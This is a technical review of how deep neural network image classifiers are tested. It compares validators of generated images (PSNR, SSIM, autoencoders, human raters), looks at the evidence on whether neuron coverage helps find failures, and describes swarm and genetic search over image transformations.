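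*Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh, 2025) requires a PSNR of at least 20 dB, a threshold taken from earlier work. This allows a mean squared error (MSE) of up to 650.25, since 255²/MSE is 100 at 20 dB. The paper's tool, SegRMT, generated images with a PSNR of 24 dB that cut the average overlap between a segmentation network's regions and the correct ones to 6.4%.

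The limit can reject a harmless change and accept one that alters the label. If a program adds 26 to every pixel and none reaches the maximum, the mean squared error is 26² = 676 and the PSNR is 19.8 dB. The image fails, although the object is just as easy to recognise. *DeepTest* added between 10 and 100, so most of its brightness settings would fail too. Now suppose the program closes the gap at the top of a small 4, so that it looks like a 9, by changing 10 pixels of a 32 × 32 greyscale image by the full 255 each. The mean squared error is 10 × 65,025 / 1,024 = 635, the PSNR is 20.1 dB, and the image passes.

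The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns as well as brightness. For a small window of the image, its standard form is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)].

The two windows have means μ and μ′, variances σ² and σ′², and covariance c. The constants C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The program averages the score over all windows, and identical images score 1.

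Adding 26 to every pixel leaves the two variances and the covariance equal, so the second factor of SSIM is 1. In a window with a mean of 100, the score is then about 0.97, so a daylight photograph would lose very little. In a completely black window, the score is about 0.01. The same change would therefore greatly lower the score of an MNIST digit, which has a black background, although the digit would still be readable. Mzoughi and colleagues chose PSNR because SSIM takes more computation and reacts to slight variations.

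Merabishvili and colleagues automatically screened their StyleGAN images, with a strict minimum SSIM of 0.95 and a cap on pixel distance. Across all their truncation settings, people still accepted only 44% to 80% of the screened MNIST images and 52% to 68% of the CIFAR-10 images, but 88% to 100% of the clothing images.

### Validators that learn from the training data

An automated validator is a program that accepts or rejects each generated image. The best-known ones use an autoencoder trained on the same images as the tested network. It reconstructs images badly when they differ from its training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image doesn't belong to the task.

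Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder whose decoder gives a mean and a spread for every pixel. From these they calculated the original image's probability and rejected the image if that probability fell below a threshold.

To set the threshold, they needed images that were certainly invalid. They used pictures of clothing for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 for the house numbers of SVHN. They then chose the threshold with the highest F-measure,

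F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of rejected images that are really invalid and R is the share of invalid images that the validator rejects. F reached 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN.

Dola and colleagues applied the validator to the output of three tools, using four CNNs for each dataset. DeepXplore changes the lighting, covers part of the image or blacks out small squares. DLFuzz adds faint noise. DeepConcolic adapts a technique that uses symbolic reasoning to find program inputs. On average, the validator rejected 42% of the tools' test images.

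Rejection rates varied very widely around the average. The validator rejected every DeepConcolic image. For the MNIST networks, it rejected over 90% of DeepXplore's covered images but under 1% of those with blacked-out squares. With the lighting change, it rejected 94% of the images for one network, 63% for another and under 1% for the other two.

The result also depends on the validator. Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment with PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel from the pixels before it. It also reached an F-measure of 0.99 on MNIST, but it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images, while the autoencoder had accepted more than half of them for every network. Telling digits from shirts is easy, so a high F-measure is weak evidence that a validator can judge a digit with faint noise.

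A validator can also guide the generator. Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, so that the search favoured images to which the autoencoder assigned a high probability. From 200 source images per dataset, this produced 191 valid tests for the four MNIST networks and 141 for SVHN, compared with 36 and 85 from DeepXplore alone. However, the same autoencoder was used to guide the search and to check the results, so the search may have found images that score well on the autoencoder but are no clearer to a person. The method doesn't establish that a particular image kept its label, and neither does DeepWalk's guarantee, which concerns the share of valid images in a whole set.

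### Do validators agree with people?

Riccio and Tonella compared two validators with human judgement. They tested DAIV, Dola and colleagues' autoencoder, and SelfOracle, which Tonella and three other researchers had built to detect unusual camera images in driving systems. SelfOracle needs no invalid examples. It fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images, and the tester chooses what share of ordinary images it may reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

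One study tested five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generative model's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points. For both MNIST and SVHN, each tool produced 100 images of a "5" that a CNN misclassified. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images of a pizza for ImageNet.

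Two people from a group of 220 on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each of the 1,080 images. They chose the class they saw or answered that the image showed none. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it any label from the task, and they count separately whether that label is the original one. In the table, "Recognisable" is the share of images that are valid, and "Label kept" is the share of valid images that still show the original class. "Recognisable" leaves out images on which the two people disagreed about validity, and "Label kept" leaves out those on which they disagreed about the class.

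| Tool | MNIST: recognisable | Label kept | SVHN: recognisable | Label kept | ImageNet: recognisable | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

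Checking that an image is recognisable is often not enough to show that it keeps its label. On SVHN, SINVAD generated convincing house numbers from images of a 5, but only 9% of them still showed a 5, so nearly all of the apparent failures were false alarms. A validator that only checks whether an image looks like a house number can't detect this.

DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN is harder to explain, because faint noise shouldn't turn a 5 into another digit. SVHN images are small and blurry and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some of the source images as well. Asking people the same questions about the unaltered images would show how many of the labels were lost because of the generator.

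The validators accepted 84% of the images on average and matched human judgements in 78% of cases, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. That is generous, because people found most of the images recognisable, so even a validator that accepted every image would usually match their judgements. The table totals Riccio and Tonella's counts for the 914 images on which both people agreed.

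| Validator | Recognisable, accepted | Recognisable, rejected | Unrecognisable, accepted | Unrecognisable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 | 216 | 55 | 40 |
| SelfOracle | 712 | 107 | 66 | 29 |

People recognised 819 of the 914 images, so a tester who accepted every image would have agreed with them 90% of the time, compared with 70% for DAIV and 81% for SelfOracle. DAIV caught 40 of the 95 unrecognisable images. SelfOracle caught 29, all of which came from DeepJanus on SVHN. Neither validator caught any on MNIST or ImageNet.

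Riccio and Tonella attribute the ImageNet result to the variety of the training photographs. The autoencoder learns so many textures and edges from them that it can reconstruct almost anything, including patchworks that mean nothing to a person.

Researchers still use SelfOracle. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) applied fog, rain, blur and contrast changes to images from MNIST, SVHN and a set of German traffic signs, generating 126,000 misclassified images. SelfOracle, again set to reject one ordinary image in 10,000, accepted 99.56% of them. The team treats this as evidence that the images are recognisable and cites Riccio and Tonella's study in support.

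The figure is much less reassuring than it looks, because with this setting an image fails only if the autoencoder reconstructs it worse than almost every training image. Heavy blur or fog may even make an image easier to reconstruct by removing the fine detail that autoencoders tend to lose. The check also doesn't test whether a traffic sign still shows the same speed limit.

### Looking for the labelled object

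If another network can recognise the object, a tester can use it to check the label directly. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) describes a tool that starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and has a language model add unusual details. A diffusion model draws each new caption, and an object detector, OWL-ViT, rejects the picture if it can't find a dragonfly. The tool keeps the remaining picture that a chosen classifier does worst on, then adds more details to its caption.

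Seven people checked 699 pictures that the detector had not yet filtered. The detector agreed with them on 521, or 75%. It rejected 99 pictures in which people saw the object and accepted 79 in which they didn't. Sivakumar and colleagues report a score of 84%, which they call recall in one place and precision in another. Only precision fits the counts well, because a recall of 84% would mean that the detector correctly rejected just one picture.

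If 84% is the precision, people saw the object in about 514 of the 699 pictures, or 74%. The detector therefore raised the share of valid pictures from 74% to 84%, but it also rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. About one accepted picture in six still lacked its object. The share of such pictures in the finished test set could be higher, because a classifier is likely to do worst on them.

### Asking people

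Human judgement is the standard for all these checks, but the results depend on how researchers ask the question. Merabishvili and colleagues showed people an image with its source class and asked whether it was a valid example. Riccio and Tonella let people choose among all ten digits without naming the expected one. The yes-or-no question is quicker, but naming the digit may encourage people to see it.

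Researchers also differ in how they treat images that judges disagree about. Merabishvili and colleagues' two judges discussed each disagreement until they settled it. Riccio and Tonella dropped disputed images, which probably raised their validity rates, since people are most likely to disagree about unclear images. For SINVAD on ImageNet, they dropped 10 of 20 images, and people recognised 6 of the other 10, which gives a rate of 60%, or 30% if the dropped images count as unclear.

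Weissl and colleagues let raters answer "unsure" and reported the share of those answers separately. They also measured how much the raters agreed and how realistic they found the images. A valid image can still be unrealistic. For example, a cartoon of a dog is recognisable, but it may be an unfair test for a network that will only see photographs. The drivers in the RMT study also judged whether the flagged predictions were wrong, which matters for steering and speed because people can't simply read the correct label off an image.

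People can't check 126,000 images, but they can check a random sample of the failures. If they judge 300 failures and find 10% invalid, the true share among all the failures is probably between about 7% and 13%. The sample should come from the failures rather than from all the generated images because invalid images are usually more common among the failures.

### Does a validator reject the cases that testers want?

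An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images should reconstruct rare ones badly. If a corner case is an image that is improbable under the training data, a perfect validator based on reconstruction error would reject every corner case. The tester would then find only unusual failures on ordinary-looking images, and could not learn, for example, how a network trained on sunny scenes handles fog.

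Riccio and Tonella's counts support this objection. DeepXplore often gave MNIST digits a grey background, which never occurs in the training images. People recognised 75 of these digits, but DAIV rejected 65 of them and SelfOracle rejected 60. DAIV also rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people recognised. Nearly all the recognisable digits from these two tools had kept their labels, so the validators discarded mostly genuine failures.

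On SVHN, both validators rejected all 46 recognisable images from DeepJanus, which draws house numbers in black and white. Few of these images had kept their label, so rejecting them discarded few usable tests.

The objection doesn't hold for every kind of rare image, since SelfOracle accepted almost all of Vekariya and colleagues' images with fog, rain and blur. The two studies suggest that these validators react more to low-level features, such as background colour, than to whether a person can recognise the object. A looser threshold would accept more of the rare images but also more of the meaningless ones. Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information from human judgements. Until such validators exist, it seems safer to have a person look at a rejected image than to delete it.

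Dola and colleagues defend the stricter approach, arguing that developers expect a network to work on data like its training data, so tests on other data take time and add little. They propose placing a validator in front of the network in the finished system to report an error for any unfamiliar image. Testers would then give the network only images that the validator accepts, and test the validator separately on a wider range of images.

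This is a good answer for a system that has such a guard and can safely stop when the guard rejects an image. Many systems have no guard, so their networks will receive the foggy image anyway. And if a guard stops a car whenever the background looks unfamiliar, the car still has a fault that its testers should find.

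## Does neuron coverage help to find failures?

A tester can't try every transformation on every source image, so the search needs a way to choose which follow-up images to work on further. Since 2017, the most common guide has been neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A test can't expose a bug in a line it never runs, so programmers look for lines that no test has run.

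Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a network, because every image passes through the same code. In *DeepXplore*, ten test images per network ran 100% of the Python code but activated less than 34% of the units.

### From one threshold to activation traces

For a set of test images T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

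N is the set of units, and out(n, x) is the output of unit n for image x, scaled so that the outputs in each layer run from 0 to 1. The table shows an invented layer of four units.

| Unit | Source image | Brighter copy | Foggy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With t = 0.5, the source image activates A and B, so coverage is 50%. The brighter copy activates the same two units, so coverage stays at 50%. The foggy copy also activates C, which raises coverage to 75%. With t = 0.75, the three images together would cover only 50% of the units, and with t = 0 they would cover all of them. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so the network may mislabel the brighter copy, which adds no coverage, and label the foggy one correctly.

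Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed several finer measures in *DeepGauge*:

- k-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each unit produced on the training images into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the test images reach. If C stayed between 0 and 0.6 in training and k = 3, the source image and the brighter copy reach two of its three sections.
- Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, such as C's output of 1.0 in fog. Strong activation coverage counts only those above the range.
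- Top-k coverage counts units that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one image. With k = 1, A and C qualify.

A later group of measures considers a whole layer at once. The list of a layer's outputs for one image is called an activation trace. Surprise coverage, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how unusual a trace is compared with those of the training images. One version calculates

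surprise(x) = d_a / d_b,

where d_a is the distance from the trace of x to the nearest training trace in the class that the network predicts, and d_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in another class. The tester divides the range of scores into equal intervals and calculates the share of intervals that the test images reach.

### The coverage-guided loop

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers. When such a search generates new images, it typically works as follows:

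1. Choose an image from a queue, which at first holds the source images.
2. Apply a transformation, and discard the result if it has changed too much.
3. Run the network on the result and record its output and activations.
4. If the output is wrong, save the image as a failure.
5. If the image activates something new, add it to the queue as a starting point for further changes.
6. Repeat until time runs out or coverage reaches a target.

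The loop is based on the assumption that a search is more likely to find errors if it exercises more of the network's behaviour. Measuring coverage needs no extra queries, because the network calculates the activations anyway, but most measures require access to the network's internal units.

### DeepXplore, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

The first tool to use neuron coverage, DeepXplore, combined it with differential testing. It starts with an image that several networks all assign to class c, chooses one network j, and alters the image to increase

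Σ F_k(x, c) − λ₁ · F_j(x, c) + λ₂ · out(n, x).

The sum runs over all the networks except j, and F_k(x, c) is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first two terms together increase as network j moves toward disagreeing with the others. The last term increases with the activation of a unit n that no test image has activated yet. DeepXplore uses gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel affects the total and changes the pixel values slightly to increase it.

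*DeepXplore* found that the coverage term made the generated images more varied, as measured by average pixel difference. This is weak evidence that coverage helps to find errors, because brightening an image also produces a large pixel difference.

TensorFuzz, by Odena and colleagues, applied the loop to neural networks. It adds random noise to images and uses a nearest-neighbour search to judge whether the resulting activations are new. It picks the next image to change at random from six: the five newest in the queue and one from anywhere in it.

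DeepHunter (2019) uses a wider range of changes, including brightness, blur and rotation. It selects an image s with probability

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ,

where g(s) is the number of times it has already changed that image and γ is a constant. The probability never falls below a fixed minimum. With γ = 20, an image that DeepHunter has changed five times has a probability of 0.75.

DeepHunter also limits how many pixels change and by how much. If the share of changed pixels is below α, they may change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a share β of the full range of 255. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 15 pixels of a 28 × 28 digit can change by any amount, or all 784 can change by up to 51. The 4 from the last section that became a 9 when ten of its 1,024 pixels changed would satisfy the rule.

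### Three coverage measures at once

Later tools search more systematically. DeepEvolution, for example, uses coverage in its fitness function. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) try to raise k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage together. These goals can conflict, because one image can't push a unit's output both outside its training range and into a section of that range.

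Each candidate in the search specifies which regions of an image to change, whether to alter brightness, contrast or blur, and by how much. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three measures. If a candidate changes the image too much, a local search changes one region at a time and continues only while coverage rises. The three measures overlap because an output above the training range counts towards both boundary and strong activation coverage.

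The table compares the many-objective tool with TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and DeepSmartFuzzer, an earlier tool that optimizes for one measure at a time. Coverage means k-multisection coverage, and the figures for the many-objective tool are from the version with local search. The failures were found in separate runs with 1,024 images.

| Tool | LeNet-1: coverage | Failures | CIFAR-10 CNN: coverage | Failures | VGG16: coverage | Failures |
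|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-objective | 86% | 87 | 63% | 662 | 50% | 547 |
| DeepSmartFuzzer | 80% | 92 | 57% | 610 | 48% | 531 |
| DeepHunter | 84% | 101 | 53% | 622 | 41% | 507 |
| TensorFuzz | 76% | 78 | 50% | 601 | 40% | 481 |

Li, Wong and colleagues conclude that high coverage and failures are correlated. On VGG16 the two rise together, but on LeNet-1 the tool with the highest coverage found fewer failures than two of the other three. The tools also use different transformations, which could explain differences in both coverage and failures. TensorFuzz mainly adds noise, which the team considers less effective than brightness, contrast and blur.

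Some failures may come from images that the network already mislabeled before the search altered them. The CIFAR-10 network is 77.68% accurate, so it would mislabel about 230 of 1,024 unaltered images. Unless the team removed them first, these images could account for more than a third of the failures in that column.

### Does coverage find the failures, or does the attack?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, had already warned against inferring too much from such a correlation. Suppose a tester adds 1,000 adversarial images to 1,000 ordinary ones. Coverage rises because the altered images produce unusual activations, and the number of failures rises because the attack was designed to cause them. The two increase together even though coverage did not help to find the failures.

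The evaluation of DeepGauge had this problem because it measured how much coverage rose when the team added adversarial images. In preliminary experiments, Li, Ma and colleagues found adversarial images throughout the finely divided space that such measures define, while natural images were very sparse there. They concluded that the reported success of high-coverage testing was more likely due to the adversarial search. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites supporting studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when the test set included adversarial images, but no significant correlation for natural images.

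Full neuron coverage doesn't rule out further failures. Sekhon and Fleming found new ones after coverage had reached 100% (*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, 2019).

### What happened when coverage went up

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption more directly by deliberately raising coverage. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a reward for spreading activity evenly across the units of a layer. They varied the weight of this reward to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They tested four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks.

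They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the test sets: the share of images that the network got wrong, how natural the images looked according to two statistical scores, and how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes. The spread matters because a test set for which the network always predicts "8" exercises little of its behaviour. They counted correlations of at least 0.7 as strong.

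| Property | Strong correlation in the desired direction | Any correlation in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The team concluded that higher coverage leads to fewer errors found, less natural images and more biased predictions. Their detailed results best support the point about naturalness. In one comparison, a test set with 33% coverage was visibly more distorted than one with 29%.

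The results suggest no consistent relation between neuron coverage and errors. At the three thresholds above zero, the average correlation for each attack was between −0.08 and 0.09. The only two strong positive correlations came from one fully connected network under one attack, so no CNN had one. The CNN ResNet56 did show moderate positive correlations in most settings.

The share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% without the coverage reward to 35% with the heaviest one. This shows that maximising coverage can make a search worse at finding errors. High coverage may not be harmful in itself, though, because adding any second goal to an attack usually makes it worse at achieving the first.

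The correlations also don't support the claim about bias. On average, higher coverage went with a slightly more even spread of predictions at every threshold. A separate experiment provides better evidence for the claim. It used 300 correctly classified digits, 30 of each class. After the search raised coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of the images "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more units than images of other digits, so the search could raise coverage by making the other digits look more like an 8.

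Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran DeepXplore and *DeepTest*'s tool, and found only one strong positive correlation, involving the spread of predictions. Many of the driving scenes these tools produced were completely white but kept their original steering angles.

Another, more basic objection is that neuron coverage ignores nearly all of the 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns of n units. Suppose one unit detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both gives 100% coverage, but it does not test a stop sign on an empty road. In practice, many units also respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so it is often unclear what activating one of them has tested.

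*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a test set may achieve high coverage simply because it has the same biases as the training set, since the units respond to features that the network learned from its training images. This objection would apply even to a much better measure. If no training image contained snow, for example, the network may have no unit for snow, and leaving snow out of the test set would then not lower coverage.

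### Replies and better measures

Harel-Canada and colleagues object to using coverage as the sole aim of a search, but they don't call it useless. Defenders of coverage mainly reply that coverage-guided tools find failures other methods miss, and that better measures would work where simple neuron coverage doesn't.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) supports the first reply. It repeated experiments from *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) and confirmed that gradient-based attacks are more effective than coverage-driven methods. But retraining a network on images from gradient-based attacks didn't repair the failures that the coverage-driven methods had found, so the two kinds of search seem to expose different weaknesses. Coverage itself may not be responsible, because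 the methods also differ in how they alter images. When the team restricted the coverage-driven methods to transformations that gradients can handle, retraining still didn't help.

The DeepWalk experiment on ResNet50 is more direct evidence that coverage guidance helps, because the tool found far more errors when it favoured directions that had already raised neuron coverage than when it moved at random. However, repeated moves in one direction may also take an image further from its source, which could cause more errors regardless of coverage.

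*NPC* (2022) proposed measuring the paths that decisions take through a network. In most cases, path coverage rose as the test set contained more misclassified images, including unaltered natural photographs. This partly answers the objection about adversarial images. However, it shows that errors tend to come with unusual activity, while a coverage-guided search depends on unusual activity tending to lead to errors. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many existing coverage measures reacted little to a test set's variety or its ability to detect defects.

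Neural Coverage (NLC), proposed in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how much the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) that NLC can fall when a tester adds images. If a unit's outputs for two images are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the test set still includes the first two.

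To deal with this, NLC's developers count an image only if it raises the value, but the result then depends on the order of the images. If the images with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the result is 62.5, but if they come last, the tool ignores them and the result is 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. Such a measure could still guide a search, but it is a poor way to decide when a network has been tested enough.

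The question was still open in 2025, when Guo and colleagues listed the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the field's unsolved problems.

### FuzzInsight: the choice of source images matters more

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage measures and three ways of choosing source images. They tested one CNN on each of four datasets: MNIST, SVHN, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100. They ran each of the 84 combinations for 15,000 rounds. The source images were all the test images that the networks classified correctly, and the transformations included fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness.

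The measures included neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage with 1,500 sections per unit, and several measures based on activation traces. The simplest of these, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), is the average distance between an image's trace and the centre of the training traces for its class. During the search, the tool keeps an image if its trace is further from that centre than the trace of the image it came from. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, where the original test images had neuron coverage of 44.9% and k-multisection coverage of 61.9%.

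| Measure guiding the search | Hours | Neuron coverage reached | k-multisection coverage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 40.1 | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| k-multisection coverage | 155.9 | 63.7% | 75.8% |
| LSCD | 2.1 | 66.2% | 79.8% |

LSCD was by far the fastest of these three because it doesn't have to track every unit. It also produced higher neuron coverage than the search designed to maximise neuron coverage. That search had the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage of the seven on all four datasets.

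Vekariya and colleagues take such results as a sign that raising one measure tends to raise the others. Another possible explanation is that the search soon runs out of new units to activate and then stops keeping images, while LSCD compares each image only with its parent and can continue. The choice of measure had little effect on the coverage reached but a very large effect on the time taken.

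How the source images were chosen made a much bigger difference. TensorFuzz's method obtained failures from only 7% of the source images on average, because it kept returning to the newest ones. DeepHunter's method obtained them from 65%, and a new method, Equalized Sampling, from 78%. Equalized Sampling skips a source image once the search has changed it and its descendants more than about 100 times.

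On SVHN, however, Equalized Sampling and DeepHunter's method both reached only about 48%. The team suggests that many of these images fail to trigger new coverage. The limit on rounds is a simpler explanation for part of the shortfall. With 24,166 source images and 15,000 rounds, no method could use more than about 62% of the images if each round starts from one.

The team then retrained each network on the failures found with one measure and tested it on those found with other measures. Average accuracy rose from 3% to 80%, with little difference between measures. The starting accuracy was bound to be low because the test images were selected as failures. The retraining and test images also came from the same source images and transformations, so the test gives little evidence of how the retrained networks would handle unfamiliar photographs or other kinds of change.

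Source selection again mattered more than the coverage measure. On CIFAR-100, retraining with Equalized Sampling's selection raised accuracy on the failures by 84 percentage points, compared with 77 for DeepHunter's and 24 for TensorFuzz's. TensorFuzz's selection also reduced accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test images by 43 points, while Equalized Sampling's raised it by 3.

Some of that contrast may come from the design of the experiment. The source images were also test images, so retraining with Equalized Sampling used altered, correctly labelled copies of most of them, while TensorFuzz's selection included copies of far fewer. A fairer comparison would measure ordinary accuracy on a separate set of photographs.

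*FuzzInsight* also doesn't test a search that ignores coverage, so it can show which coverage measure takes the least computation, but not whether using any of them finds more failures than applying random transformations to evenly chosen source images.

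## How do search algorithms find transformations that cause failures?

Most of the coverage-guided tools in the last section choose an image that activated something new in the network and change it again at random. Other tools search among the transformations, scoring each candidate by its effect on the network and using the scores to decide which candidates to try next.

### From a transformation to a vector

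Three numbers are enough to describe a transformation that brightens an image, raises its contrast and then rotates it. For example, (20, 1.3, −8) means adding 20 to every pixel value, multiplying the values by 1.3 and rotating the image by −8 degrees. A search algorithm can work on such a list, or vector, without being designed for images. The tester sets a lower and an upper limit for each number, as with the hand-set ranges of simpler tools. Many tools also include numbers that switch a transformation on (1) or off (0).

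The vector is far shorter than the image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, while a combination of ten transformations may need only 15 numbers. But even ten settings for each of 15 numbers give 10¹⁵ combinations, so no tool can try them all. Instead, the algorithm works with a population, a group of perhaps ten to fifty vectors:

1. Choose the first vectors at random within the limits.
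2. Apply each vector to one or more source images and run the network on the results. Save any failures.
3. Calculate each vector's fitness, a score for how useful its results were.
4. Use the vectors with high fitness to make new ones, and return to step 2.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they make the new vectors. A genetic algorithm combines two existing vectors (crossover) and then makes small random changes (mutations). For example, taking the first two numbers from (20, 1.3, −8) and the third from (−40, 1.8, 5) gives (20, 1.3, 5), and a mutation might then change the 5 to a 7.

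A swarm algorithm moves the vectors around instead. In particle swarm optimisation, the oldest algorithm of this kind used below, each vector x has a velocity v. The algorithm stores the best position p that this vector has visited and the best position g that any vector has visited. In every round, it calculates

v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

and then adds v to x. Here w, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and r₁ and r₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose x is a rotation of 4 degrees that last moved by 1 degree, its own best value is 6 and the swarm's best is 8. If w = 0.7 and both products c·r equal 0.75, the rotation changes by 0.7 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.2 degrees, to 9.2. It overshoots both of the best known values, which is one way the swarm comes to try new ones.

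These algorithms need only the fitness, not gradients. Ben Braiek (2022), in *Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Software Systems*, considers this their main advantage. He argues that gradient methods change pixel values efficiently but can't handle more complex changes, such as rotating the image or erasing part of it. Greedy searches like *DeepTest*'s can use any transformation, but they mostly modify images that were already promising.

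### DeepEvolution: seven swarms in search of coverage

*DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) tried seven swarm algorithms on the same task. Each vector holds the settings of a compound transformation. The tool first changes the contrast, brightness, blur and sharpness of the source image and adds small random changes to its pixels. It keeps the result and makes four more versions of it, one translated, one scaled, one sheared and one rotated, so each vector produces five follow-up images from one source image. The tool never combines two geometric changes, because that would produce more meaningless images. It also rejects images whose structural similarity to the source is too low.

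The fitness of a vector is

α · L + β · G,

where L (for "local") is the number of units that the follow-up image activates and its source image doesn't. G (for "global") is the number of units that no earlier test image, original or generated, has activated. Ben Braiek and Khomh set α to 0.1 and β to 1. Suppose one image activates 30 units that its source didn't, and 4 of these are new to the whole test. It scores 3 + 4 = 7. Another image that activates 50 units its source didn't, none of them new to the test, scores only 5. Later in the search, when almost every unit has been active at some point, G is usually zero and the local term takes over.

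Under the global term, a unit no longer counts once an image has activated it, so the same vector would score lower a second time. A swarm algorithm that stores its best positions may then keep moving towards one that would activate no new units.

The experiments used LeNet, a small CNN, on MNIST, and CifarNet on CIFAR-10, with samples of 50 and 100 source images. Each search had ten vectors and ran for ten rounds. The results are averages over at least three runs. The table shows the results for 100 source images. The last column comes from a separate experiment on MNIST.

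| Algorithm | MNIST: coverage | Errors | CIFAR-10: coverage | Errors | Quantisation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source images only) | 50.89% | – | 53.16% | – | – |
| Bat | 96.35% | 963 | 97.99% | 642 | 70 |
| Cuckoo search | 96.12% | 3,499 | 98.30% | 3,001 | 136 |
| Whale | 95.91% | 3,601 | 97.68% | 2,335 | 69 |
| Moth flame | 95.10% | 2,955 | 97.52% | 2,387 | 78 |
| Grey wolf | 94.55% | 2,411 | 97.83% | 1,929 | 103 |
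| Particle swarm | 94.04% | 2,913 | 97.49% | 2,403 | 86 |
| Multi-verse | 90.06% | 774 | 96.54% | 764 | 66 |
| TensorFuzz | – | – | – | – | 17 |

All seven algorithms nearly doubled neuron coverage, but coverage poorly predicted the number of errors found. On MNIST, the bat algorithm reached the highest coverage and found 963 errors, while the whale algorithm found 3,601 with slightly lower coverage. On CIFAR-10, the bat algorithm had the second-highest coverage but found the fewest errors. Ben Braiek and Khomh suggest that the bat algorithm's default settings keep it too close to transformations it has already found. That may explain why it found few errors, but it is hard to reconcile with its high coverage.

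The error counts look large partly because the searches made so many images. Ten vectors, ten rounds and five images per vector come to about 500 follow-up images for each source image, or 50,000 for the sample of 100. The whale algorithm's errors would then be about 7% of the images and the bat algorithm's about 2%, before any images are rejected.

Ben Braiek and Khomh didn't run a random search. They compared coverage only with that of the source images, so the experiment shows that 50,000 altered images activate more units than 100 unaltered ones, which isn't surprising. Drawing 100 random vectors within the same limits might have produced similar coverage and a similar number of errors. The differences between the algorithms do show that how vectors are chosen matters. But without a random baseline, we can't tell whether the whale algorithm is good at finding errors or the bat algorithm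 is unusually bad at it.

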